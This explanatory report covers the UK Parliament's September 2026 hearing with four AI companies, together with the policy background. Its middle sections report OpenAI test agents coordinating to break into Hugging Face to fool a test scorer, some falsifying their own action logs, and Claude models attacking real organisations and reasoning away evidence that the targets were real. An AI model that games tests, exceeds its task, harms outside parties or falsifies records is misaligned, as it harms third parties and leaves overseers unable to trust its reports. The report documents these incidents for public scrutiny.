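# The UK Parliament's September 2026 summons of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta over AI safety

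## What did MPs do in September 2026, and who was called?

On 22 September 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, four of the companies that build the most capable AI systems, and invited them to an urgent hearing on AI safety in Parliament on 13 October. The letters came from the committee's chair, the Labour MP Liam Byrne. He asked the companies ten questions, on matters such as compulsory safety testing and the reporting of serious incidents, and gave them until 29 September to confirm that they would send someone. LBC reported in *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to face MPs amid AI safety concerns* that he also wanted written answers before the hearing.

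Byrne's stated reason was that recent warnings from industry leaders and whistleblowers had shown British policy and international agreements to be "not yet fit for the future". The fullest account of the letters is Koopman's report for the London business newspaper City AM, *OpenAI and Anthropic summoned to parliament as AI fears grow* (2026). City AM and LBC both wrote that MPs had "summoned" the companies. *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's own notice, uses the word "inviting". Whether the committee could have ordered them to come is a separate legal question.

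The letters concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The committee also invited the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests such models and researches their risks. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament on 5 March, the minister Narayan (2026) said AISI's job is to deepen understanding of frontier AI risks and work with companies to assess and manage them. AISI has no legal power over those companies.

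### The four companies

Byrne wrote to people with quite different jobs, and only one of them attended. The table compares the addressees Koopman named with the witnesses in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's official listing, *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026).

| Company | Addressee of the letter | Witness on 13 October |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Tom Duff Gordon, head of policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa | Tom Duff Gordon |
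| Anthropic | Pip White, head of UK and Ireland | Lord Booth-Smith, head of policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa |
| Google DeepMind | Koray Kavukcuoglu, senior vice-president | Owen Larter, senior director |
| Meta | Derya Matras, vice-president for Europe, the Middle East and Africa | Rob Sherman, vice-president for global policy |

All four companies sent public policy specialists in place of the addressees. Byrne's request allowed this, since he had asked only for "an appropriate representative". Google DeepMind's specialist replaced Kavukcuoglu, the only AI researcher among the addressees.

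The committee's notice did not explain why it chose these four companies. Microsoft was an obvious omission, but Hugh Milward, its UK vice-president for corporate affairs, had already given evidence to the committee on 14 April, in a session about Britain's competitiveness, which may be why MPs did not ask again. SpaceX's AI unit, which makes the Grok models, had not appeared before the committee at all. New York City Council did pursue the unit that autumn. According to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*, the same four companies sent people to a council hearing on 5 October, and the council's speaker said she would ask a judge to enforce a subpoena against SpaceX's unit.

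The nearest thing to a criterion for choosing the four companies comes from the day after the London hearing, when the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) called them "the four hyper-scalers". That word normally means firms that run enormous cloud data centres, a description that fits Google well but Anthropic badly. A list based on it would have started with Microsoft and Amazon.

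### What a select committee can do

A select committee is a cross-party group of MPs that examines a government department or a subject, takes evidence and publishes reports. It belongs to Parliament, and much of its work is questioning the government. LBC wrongly attributed the inquiry into the economic strategy for AI to the government, reporting that the October hearing would take place "as the government concludes its inquiry". The inquiry was the committee's, and ministers had given evidence to it.

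An inquiry is a committee's investigation of one topic. MPs announce what they want to find out, take written submissions up to a deadline and then question witnesses at hearings, which are usually public. Parliament calls the witnesses' testimony oral evidence and publishes a transcript with every question numbered. In the AI inquiry, the numbers ran from 1 on 14 April to 237 at the end of the hearing on 8 July.

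Most inquiries end in a report with recommendations. The report cannot change the law, fine a company or keep a model off the market. By convention the government has to reply, but how much it concedes varies a good deal, even within a single reply. WiredGov's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026) describes the government's October 2026 reply to a different committee's report on digital government. Ministers agreed to write a strategy for escaping dependence on single suppliers, and promised an action plan on outdated computer systems by the end of the year. They would neither accept nor rule out using the break clause in a health data contract with the American software company Palantir. They declined to identify the public bodies with poor data practices, and did not engage with the proposal for a Government Chief Digital Officer. The committee's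 chair could then criticise the reply in public, make a statement to MPs and write more letters.

Publishing letters is one way MPs can put pressure on companies, which suffer very little if they ignore a private request. The letters of 22 September were on Parliament's website, with the hearing date, before any of the four companies had answered.

### From jobs to safety

The letters grew out of an inquiry into business and work rather than AI safety. The Business and Trade Committee, as it was then called, opened *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026) on 10 March. According to the committee's inquiry page, the aim was to understand how AI would benefit and harm British businesses and workers, and to recommend priorities to the government. Submissions of written evidence closed on 3 April.

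Safety was a small part of the Business and Trade Committee's first hearing, on 14 April. The committee advertised the hearing with the question of where Britain stood in the race "to develop (and regulate)" frontier AI, and planned to spend most of it on competitiveness, energy-hungry infrastructure and finance. But one of the first two witnesses, the computer scientist Dame Wendy Hall, raised the testing of products before release. In the committee's transcript, she calls the current situation "a wild west" in which companies can release anything to the public. She also saw a large element of marketing in Anthropic's description of its Mythos model as too dangerous to release, and said that AI companies "cry wolf all the time". She thought there was still time to work out how to measure what is safe.

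In June the Business and Trade Committee heard from a bank, manufacturers, small-business groups, a trade union and a county council. It wanted to know what businesses and workers thought of AI, and was particularly worried that Britain was slower than other countries at helping small firms adopt it.

The Business and Trade Committee announced its third hearing, on 8 July, as the "final session" of its inquiry. Byrne welcomed everyone to the first panel "as we wrap up our inquiry on artificial intelligence", and later introduced three ministers as the committee's final panel. The figures that the committee published for the day were about adoption and exposure, with one in four British businesses using AI and around 70% of workers in jobs where it could replace or augment what they did. Byrne said that the race for AI leadership would be won "by preparing the best workforce". Eleven weeks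 later, he asked companies what would make them stop developing a model.

Part of the explanation is that the committee had asked in July to meet AISI, and nobody confirmed the request for almost two months. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter of 7 September to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, Byrne (2026) complained that the date AISI had finally proposed fell in the party conference recess, when MPs would be away. He called the meeting "central" to the evidence the committee needed to conclude its workforce inquiry, and wanted an answer by 15 September. The letter mostly expresses the chairman's irritation at the delay and does not mention dangerous models.

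On 15 September Byrne wrote to de Zoete again, in a changed tone. *Former Anthropic researcher behind 'AI could kill us' warning called to UK parliament* (Koopman, 2026) reported that he now called AISI to give evidence on 13 October, citing growing public concern over "inadequately governed" AI development. Between the two letters, a researcher named Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. MPs also invited Coxon, but he was not among the witnesses on the day. The date was therefore set, and AISI called, a week before the companies heard that they were wanted.

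In the letters of 22 September, Byrne linked AI safety to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's existing inquiry through the idea of trust. "Trust has emerged as the core issue in our inquiry", he wrote, meaning confidence both that AI is safe and that workers and businesses can prosper as it spreads. The link is reasonable enough, since a firm that distrusts a technology will be slow to buy it. It was also convenient for MPs, who could hold a safety hearing without first setting up a safety inquiry. The committee still described the session as part of its work on Britain's economic strategy for AI.

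That description changed on 14 October, when the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee launched a long-term inquiry, "AI adoption, safety and governance", and said the inquiry had opened with the previous day's hearing. The inquiry has no fixed end. MPs plan to keep it open as individual pieces of work finish, and to call for written evidence on particular questions as they arise.

### A new name and an overlapping committee

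The committee's name changed during these events, so documents from the same year carry two names. After Andy Burnham became Prime Minister in July 2026, the government announced the abolition of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Machinery of government changes* (2026) lists the Cabinet Office, the culture department and an enlarged Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade as taking over the abolished department's duties.

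Select committees mostly mirror government departments, so the Commons had to reorganise its committees too. Research Agenda's *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026) set out the changes to the House's standing orders, its permanent rules, due on 14 September. The Business and Trade Committee would continue its existing work, add "Innovation" and "Science" to its title, and oversee the enlarged department. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, which had lost its department, would become the Science and Technology Committee, and its official remit would shrink to the Government Office for Science.

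This made Byrne's committee the lead committee for the department that now had science and innovation in its name, but it was not the only committee working on AI. Chi Onwurah, who chaired the science committee, had already written to the AI minister on 4 September. Her House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) asked about OpenAI agents that had escaped the limits of a test in July, and also raised the running of ARIA, a state agency that funds high-risk research. Three days later, Byrne wrote to the Business Secretary about ARIA too, in the Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026).

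AISI does not fit neatly within either committee's remit. The Argentine news site Infobae, which covered the October hearing, reported that AISI comes under the Cabinet Office, while the minister responsible for AI works across that office and the business department. When de Zoete finally gave evidence, a senior official from each department sat beside him.

### Timeline, March to December 2026

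- **10 March:** The Business and Trade Committee opens its inquiry on AI, business and the workforce.
- **14 April, 16 June and 8 July:** It holds three hearings and describes the July one as the last.
- **July:** The committee asks to meet AISI. The government announces the abolition of the science department.
- **7 September:** Byrne complains to AISI about the delay.
- **14 September:** The date set for the Commons to change the committee's name and remit.
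- **15 September:** Byrne calls AISI to give evidence on 13 October.
- **22 September:** The committee invites OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta to the same hearing.
- **29 September:** Deadline for the companies to confirm.
- **13 October:** Former AI company employees and researchers, the four companies and government officials give evidence on three panels.
- **14 October:** The committee announces its inquiry on AI adoption, safety and governance.
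- **November:** The committee publishes its report, *Guardrails for Growth*. The Society for Computers and Law, in *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, summarises its main demands as a new law and a regulator separate from AISI.
- **27 November:** Byrne asks Anthropic for the unredacted version of a report on its use of AI in research, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.
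- **4 December:** White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, declines on the company's behalf. Byrne (2026), in a reply with the same title, asks again the same day, this time for a confidential copy by 11 December.

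## Why did MPs act at that moment?

Byrne attributed the timing of his letters to the "warnings of industry leaders and whistleblowers in recent weeks". LBC cited a researcher's resignation from Anthropic and an essay by Anthropic's chief executive in its report on the letters. Both came about a fortnight earlier and fit Byrne's description better than anything else that September.

An incident in July lay behind these warnings, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. Byrne showed no sign of reacting to it at first, and his letter to AISI of 7 September, almost seven weeks after OpenAI had admitted responsibility, did not mention it. When he wrote again, he cited public concern about AI. In the eight days before that second letter, a Labour MP had introduced a bill to ban superintelligence (AI that would far exceed human abilities), the Anthropic researcher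 had resigned, more than 70 parliamentarians had backed the ban, Anthropic's chief executive had called for a slowdown and another committee had demanded a new AI law. The warnings therefore seem to have moved Byrne more than the break-in did. But his committee also asked about the reporting of serious incidents, including deceptive behaviour by AI systems and loss of control, and those questions bear directly on the July break-in.

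Byrne gave a blunter purpose after the hearing. He told Wired that he had wanted to expose how far apart the companies were and to show that nobody could trust voluntary self-regulation, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026). He said this after the companies had disagreed in front of him, so it is weaker evidence of his purpose in September.

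### The break-in at Hugging Face

On the evening of 8 July, AI agents in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI started leaving messages for one another, although the company had meant to keep them apart. Hours earlier, the committee had held what it thought was its last hearing on AI.

An agent is an AI model that works through a task by itself, using software tools. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking problems. In each problem, the agent has to break into a piece of software and bring back a hidden string of data as proof. Some of the problems had no solution, which their designers had not intended. OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards it puts on its public products.

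METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest outside account of the next five days. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files over an improvised message board. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. People had previously believed that one or two agents were responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

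The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Press accounts commonly said they were trying to steal the answers, but they already had those. METR found that within hours they had worked out a general way to produce the right data for any of their problems. In their logged reasoning, they assumed that the scorer would also check how each agent had got its answer and would fail the ones that had cheated. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built such a check, and the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anybody.

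Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but joined in anyway. Others tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The agents did all this in pursuit of a test score. Hundreds of them cooperated against an unrelated company without human instruction or any larger goal.

OpenAI was slow to notice that its own AI had attacked Hugging Face. Forlini (2026) gave the dates in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 17 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alarm at OpenAI went off on 19 July, staff found evidence on 20 July that the intruder was theirs, and the company said so publicly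 on 21 July.

OpenAI wrote in its technical report that the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype "not intended for release". This matters for British policy because Byrne's committee later asked about compulsory testing before release, and a rule limited to models intended for release would not have covered this prototype.

METR acknowledged the limits of its work. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and looked mainly at one week. They had so much material that they gave much of the reading to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR said there were no important cuts beyond those marked in the text. The number of attackers is still fairly reliable, because OpenAI told the Washington Examiner that it was accurate. The company called the incident a "warning shot"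 for itself and for the world.

### Anthropic, Meta and AISI's own test

OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that its Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. The instructions described the test as a simulation without internet access, but Claude did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that provided the test environment.

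In the most serious case, Claude attacked a real company whose web address matched the invented target's name, and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, it uploaded malicious software to a public site, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

When there were signs that the targets were real, the oldest of the three models involved carried on, Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility but reasoned its way out of it, and the newest stopped. Anthropic found this mildly encouraging, and argued that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the effort to make a model act as its makers intend. A month later the company was less comfortable. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also blamed the models' habit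 of explaining away awkward evidence and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

On 4 August, AISI reported that during one of its own cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, so the incident could not be blamed on a connection left open by mistake.

By late August, Meta had also reported a similar incident, according to the Washington Examiner, so three of the four companies that Byrne would invite had now admitted to one. That made it hard to keep treating the July break-in as one firm's carelessness, though the Claude models in Anthropic's three cases had each worked alone, without the coordination seen at OpenAI.

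### Warnings from inside the companies

Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI before joining Anthropic, resigned in the second week of September. In his parting statement, quoted in LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, he said that the race between companies to build a superintelligence that could improve itself was "gambling with our lives", and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was "acting responsibly". He said the people building AI "earnestly believe" that it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt".

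Coxon's claim about what former colleagues privately believed became harder to dismiss on 9 September, when one of them, Evan Hubinger, wrote on X that it was correct. Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans at more than 10% within the next decade. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026) reproduced the post in full. Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

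Hubinger did not explain in the post how he reached the figure, which was his personal judgement and covered a longer period than Coxon's "end of the decade". The post was news because he was in charge of making Anthropic's models safe, and he was saying publicly that the company was "not clearly on track" to do this for the models that worried him most.

Anthropic's chief executive followed on 12 September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which called on the industry to slow the rate at which it makes models more capable. His first reason was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its own successors. His second was the Hugging Face break-in. He thought that a more capable swarm of agents that behaved as badly could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that within six to 12 months such a swarm might be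 able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The forecast assumes that abilities would keep growing at the new speed while behaviour stayed as it was in July.

Amodei proposed three steps:

- **Evaluators inside the companies.** Each leading company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access that an employee has. They would check whether it kept its safety promises, and they would report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and called on governments to require it of the others.
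- **Agreement among companies in democracies.** They would settle common safety standards and limits on the speed of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult and would need government support.
- **Agreement between governments.** Democracies would try to come to terms with authoritarian states, as far as anyone could verify that the other side was complying.

Amodei was not asking anyone to stop training models. He wrote that earlier proposals for a pause, made since 2023, had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He thought researchers could learn this from current models, and that even an extra year or two of work on them would greatly reduce the risk.

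Amodei's rivals quickly agreed with him. *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown* (Day, 2026) reported replies from Elon Musk and Sam Altman on the day the essay appeared. Musk's reply amounted to "Dario is right", and Altman promised that OpenAI would admit independent evaluators on the same terms. According to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed "towards the right path forward" but that the details still needed work. The article listed no supporters from Meta.

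The heads of three technology companies had said publicly that the industry should go more slowly. Their statements were useful to the committee, which has no power to make law, because ministers tend to worry that regulation will drive such companies away. MPs could now ask the companies' representatives whether they would accept a legal duty to do what their bosses had endorsed on social media.

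### Hype before a share sale?

Donald Trump dismissed the fears about AI as "sick conspiracies", LBC reported. In a post that month, quoted in the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Three of the four companies Byrne invited are American, and the fourth, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American group. Any British rule would have to bind these companies even though the US president saw no need for one.

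Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, argued in a Fox News interview quoted by LBC that the United States risked falling behind China if it waited for a major accident before tightening its rules. Safety standards, he argued, were therefore a way to stay ahead.

Other doubters pointed to Anthropic's financial interests. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time, and saying that its product might end the world also implied that the product was extraordinarily powerful. Dame Wendy Hall had made much the same complaint to Byrne's committee in April. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) made the most thorough version of this criticism that September. Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial competition made the risks worse, and accepted that Amodei's concern might be genuine. But Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow down. It had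 made a profit two quarters in a row and was talking of a potential market worth $30 trillion. Karpf objected to letting such a company, or the industry generally, decide how it should be policed.

Amodei's essay gives this objection some support, since he wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A leading company has an obvious interest in a slowdown that preserves its lead. The objection is weaker against Coxon, who was attacking his former employer just before its share sale. It does not apply to the Hugging Face break-in, which embarrassed OpenAI and which outside investigators had examined.

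Darren Jones, a former Cabinet minister, thought that governments need not settle the question of motive. In an open letter to the Prime Minister and the heads of the United Nations and the OECD, quoted by LBC, he wrote that opinions ranged from "the end of humanity" to "marketing hype", but that "Either way, governments must now step in." His argument has some merit, because if the companies are sincere they are asking for supervision, and if they are exaggerating, their assurances are a poor substitute for it. The argument is less helpful on what the rules should be, because rules written in response to exaggerated fears could end up protecting the leading companies from competition.

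### Pressure in Westminster

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee was the first parliamentary committee to respond in writing to the break-in. On 4 September its chair, Chi Onwurah, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, with four questions. She asked what the incident meant for Britain's AI safety framework, what duties companies had to report such incidents, and how confident ministers were in the companies' testing before release. She also asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough, or whether the government was considering statutory requirements. Byrne's questions to the companies 18 days later covered many of the same issues.

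Alex Sobel, a Labour backbencher, went much further on 8 September by introducing a bill to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence. The campaign group ControlAI drafted it, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). The bill defines superintelligence as a system that could seriously damage national security because it can displace, evade or disable the human authorities responsible. This prohibition is awkward because nobody may know whether a system fits the definition until after building it. To deal with this, the bill would also have the government monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources and inputs that could go into making one.

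More than 70 MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham to support the bill in a letter dated 11 September. They also wanted him to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that the group included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, Robin Butler. Its members ranged from Labour's John McDonnell to the Conservative Zac Goldsmith.

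ControlAI, which published the letter, was scathing about Amodei's proposal. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Andrea Miotti argued that developing superintelligence more slowly would do nothing to reduce the danger of building it. Amodei's reply, in effect, is that the extra time would be used to make superintelligence safe. The two sides disagree about whether anyone can control a superintelligence, and nothing that happened that summer could settle the question.

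Downing Street declined to back the bill, saying it was not the right approach, Stan reported. Without government support, the bill had little chance of passing. Private members' bills rarely become law, and MPs often use them to draw attention to an issue, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

Ministers also rejected a more modest proposal from Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, to give the state a last-resort power to order the emergency shutdown of an AI model. On 11 September a government spokesperson replied that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking a model in the UK would not stop people developing or misusing it elsewhere. Officials did say they were exploring whether "further targeted interventions" might be needed, according to LBC, but the government had no proposal of its own at a time when several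 other people did.

Burnham had been no more specific in the Commons on 9 September. The Liberal Democrat leader, Sir Ed Davey, asked him about a report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. Burnham agreed that AI posed "risks to our national security", said it could also help keep the country safe, and pointed out that Narayan now had a seat at the Cabinet table.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party group of MPs and peers, published its report on 14 September. It called for an AI bill that would place heavier duties on riskier systems and lighter ones on the rest. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* lists the main proposals:

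- an outright ban on some uses of AI, possibly including subliminal techniques and improper profiling
- approval in advance for other systems with a high risk of violating human rights
- a duty on everyone in the supply chain, from designer to user, to take steps against unacceptable risks
- a requirement to tell people when AI is involved in decisions that significantly affect them
- stronger safeguards on automated decisions, because the mere presence of a human in the process is not enough
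- a single independent oversight body, set up by statute, with the power to punish wrongdoing.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights report was mainly about privacy, discrimination and people's ability to challenge decisions that a machine has helped to make, and little of it dealt with rogue agents. Committee reports take months to prepare, so its publication two days after Amodei's essay was almost certainly a coincidence. But the report also found that British regulators had no power to test AI systems before release, or to stop the release of one that posed unacceptable risks, and this finding bore directly on the matter Byrne was about to take up.

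The human rights committee's chair was Alex Sobel, who had introduced the superintelligence bill six days earlier. One backbencher was therefore responsible for more of Parliament's sudden alarm than the number of initiatives suggests. But the 70 signatures and the cross-party report show that the concern extended well beyond him, and Byrne did not need to cite either to know that a hearing would attract interest.

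Burnham was due to give his first speech to the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September, the day of Byrne's letters. Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* reported that he hoped to be an "honest broker" between countries and to find a "sweet spot" between doom-mongering and having no further guardrails. By then, more than 20 countries, including Germany, Canada and Ireland, had backed a Finnish-led declaration in favour of human control of AI and compulsory testing of frontier models before release, but Britain had not signed. Darren Jones, who wanted Britain to sign, partly explained this by saying that Britain had special access to American models through AISI, so the government would want to stay in step with Washington.

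## What checks on AI models did Britain have?

In September 2026 no British authority could make a company submit a frontier model for testing or stop it from releasing one. AISI tested many of the most capable models before release, but only when their makers agreed. The special access to American models that Darren Jones had mentioned therefore depended on the companies' consent, and that month it became clear that the US government could also interfere with it.

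Britain regulates AI mainly where somebody uses it. If a bank uses a model to decide who gets a loan, the Financial Conduct Authority can investigate the bank. The medicines regulator oversees software that diagnoses patients, and the Information Commissioner's Office enforces data protection law against anyone who mishandles personal data, including AI developers. Conservative ministers settled on this approach in 2023 and Labour kept it. The approach is sensible enough, since the same model may write advertising copy in one office and assess insurance claims in the next, and insurance regulators know more about insurance than a general AI regulator would.

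The approach works poorly for abilities of the model itself, such as finding and exploiting flaws in other people's software. Such abilities can cause harm in any sector, even before the model has any customers, as happened at Hugging Face in July.

### How AISI tests a model

AISI's access to models began with a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Sunak recalled that the pace of development was "surprising even to them". That November, he announced the AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, at the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety. Ministers gave it its present name in February 2025 to emphasise security. In *Letter AI Security Institute*, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary at the time, still warned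 that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them.

AISI tests models under agreements with their developers, which let its staff use a model before its release. It had such agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and others by April 2026, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told the Business and Trade Committee on 8 July that AISI had evaluated all the core recent models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. He did not mention Meta, the fourth company that Byrne later called.

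The company also sets its own launch date, so AISI may have little time to test a model before release. Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat on the committee, pointed out in July that AISI had produced only interim results on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a "compressed testing window".

AISI then looks for dangerous abilities and behaviour. Narayan listed hacking, help with building biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, and failures of alignment. techUK (2024), the technology industry's trade body, summarised three of the methods in AISI's early work:

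- Red teaming, in which experts try to break through the safeguards that stop a model from answering dangerous requests.
- Human uplift tests, which assess how far a model would help someone who wanted to do real harm.
- Agent tests, which examine what AI agents built on the model can do.

To test hacking, AISI builds "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that the model has to attack. One imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps to complete. *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* (Farrell, 2026) reported that in April 2026 an early version of Anthropic's Mythos became the first model to complete all 32 steps unaided. AISI tested a newer version a month later. It beat a range called The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, and another called Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, in three of ten, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance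 rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026).

Figures like these are better read as the minimum a model can do. AISI had limited each model to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per task so that it could compare models over time, and recent models did better when they had more. AISI also estimated that models' hacking ability had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024; its estimate the previous November had been every eight months. Both Mythos and GPT-5.5 were ahead of even the faster trend. A test result can therefore go out of date in a few months, which is one reason AISI considers repeated testing essential.

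AISI tells the company what it found, so the company can strengthen its safeguards before release. AISI also shares what it has learned with the national security agencies and the National Cyber Security Centre, which can use it to protect critical infrastructure. A private evaluator could also report to the company, but a state body can much more easily share findings with security agencies and use the government's national security expertise to design its tests.

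If a model's safeguards change after AISI tests them, the public may get a version that AISI has not examined. Maynard said this had happened with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, where AISI had been unable to verify that the final configuration worked. Narayan disputed any suggestion that AISI had failed to evaluate the models and offered to send the committee more detail. Both men could have been right, because AISI could have tested a model's abilities thoroughly without confirming that its final safeguards worked.

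Companies include some of the results in the safety documents that accompany a new model, and AISI publishes others on its own site, but no law sets out what AISI or a company must disclose. AISI published detailed results on the first version of Mythos within six days of Anthropic's announcement. Two days after that, the government wrote an open letter to business leaders about the heightened risk of cyberattack. Farrell thought few governments had ever reacted so fast to an advance in AI.

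A company that ignores the results faces no legal consequences. If AISI found something alarming and the company released the model anyway, the government could warn people and repair what damage it could. "We cannot stop those models going out, can we?" Maynard asked. Narayan agreed that Britain could not, and said it could not stop capable models coming out of China either. He wanted the country to prepare for dangerous models by protecting its infrastructure and institutions, because he did not think anyone could contain such models completely.

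### The law that Labour promised

Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 general election pledged binding regulation for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI models. In the King's Speech later that month, which set out its programme, the new government said it would seek to establish appropriate legislation, but it did not name a bill. In November 2024 Kyle said that a law would follow within a year and would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding. By September 2026 the government had still not introduced a bill.

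Ministers' language changed as the delay went on. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether AISI would gain binding regulatory functions. Baroness Lloyd of Effra's reply, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), began with the government's optimism about AI and described AISI as committed to "rigorous, scientific research".

Narayan gave the fullest defence of the delay on 8 July, in answer to Maynard. He said that, as far as he knew, no country outside the United States had gained access to unreleased models by passing a law. Britain was the only one that could test the closed models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, he said, and it had gained this access by building an institute that the companies wanted to work with, which he called "state capacity". He argued that changing the method might put this access at risk, so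 anyone proposing a law had to show that it would do better. He was "not at all ruling out" putting the arrangement into statute at some point.

This argument was reasonable in July, when the results supported it, but it had an obvious weakness, which Narayan more or less admitted. He said that none of the three companies trained its models in Britain, and called the ability to test them "very tenuous". Byrne had already reminded him that the United States had "delayed our access to particular advanced models in recent weeks".

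Maynard also quoted a government report, *AI Scenarios 2030*, which AISI had helped to write. The report warned that without government intervention AI could do serious and "potentially even existential" harm. Narayan replied that this was one of several scenarios and fairly unlikely, though he took it seriously because so much was at stake. He proposed deeper research, more investment in AI and a more resilient society, but no new duty on the companies.

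The legislation ministers did mention that afternoon was meant to loosen rules. Blair McDougall, then a business minister, said he expected AI to feature heavily in the Regulators (Growth Objective) Bill, which would expand the use of "sandboxes", where firms try out new products under relaxed regulation. He gave clinical trials and self-steering ships as examples. The bill may well help those industries, but it had little to do with the manifesto pledge.

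### The model that AISI did not see

American restrictions on access to AI models tightened throughout the summer. In June the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models after discovering a way round their safeguards, and Anthropic withdrew the models for several weeks. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that by 18 July the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In August the Financial Times reported that the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of how losing access to the newest models would affect Britain.

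Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without AISI having tested it. This was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release testing, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The company gave the model only to approved partners because its safeguards were weaker than an ordinary product's. Anthropic considered Mythos 5.1 its most advanced model for biology and cybersecurity, two of the concerns AISI was set up to address.

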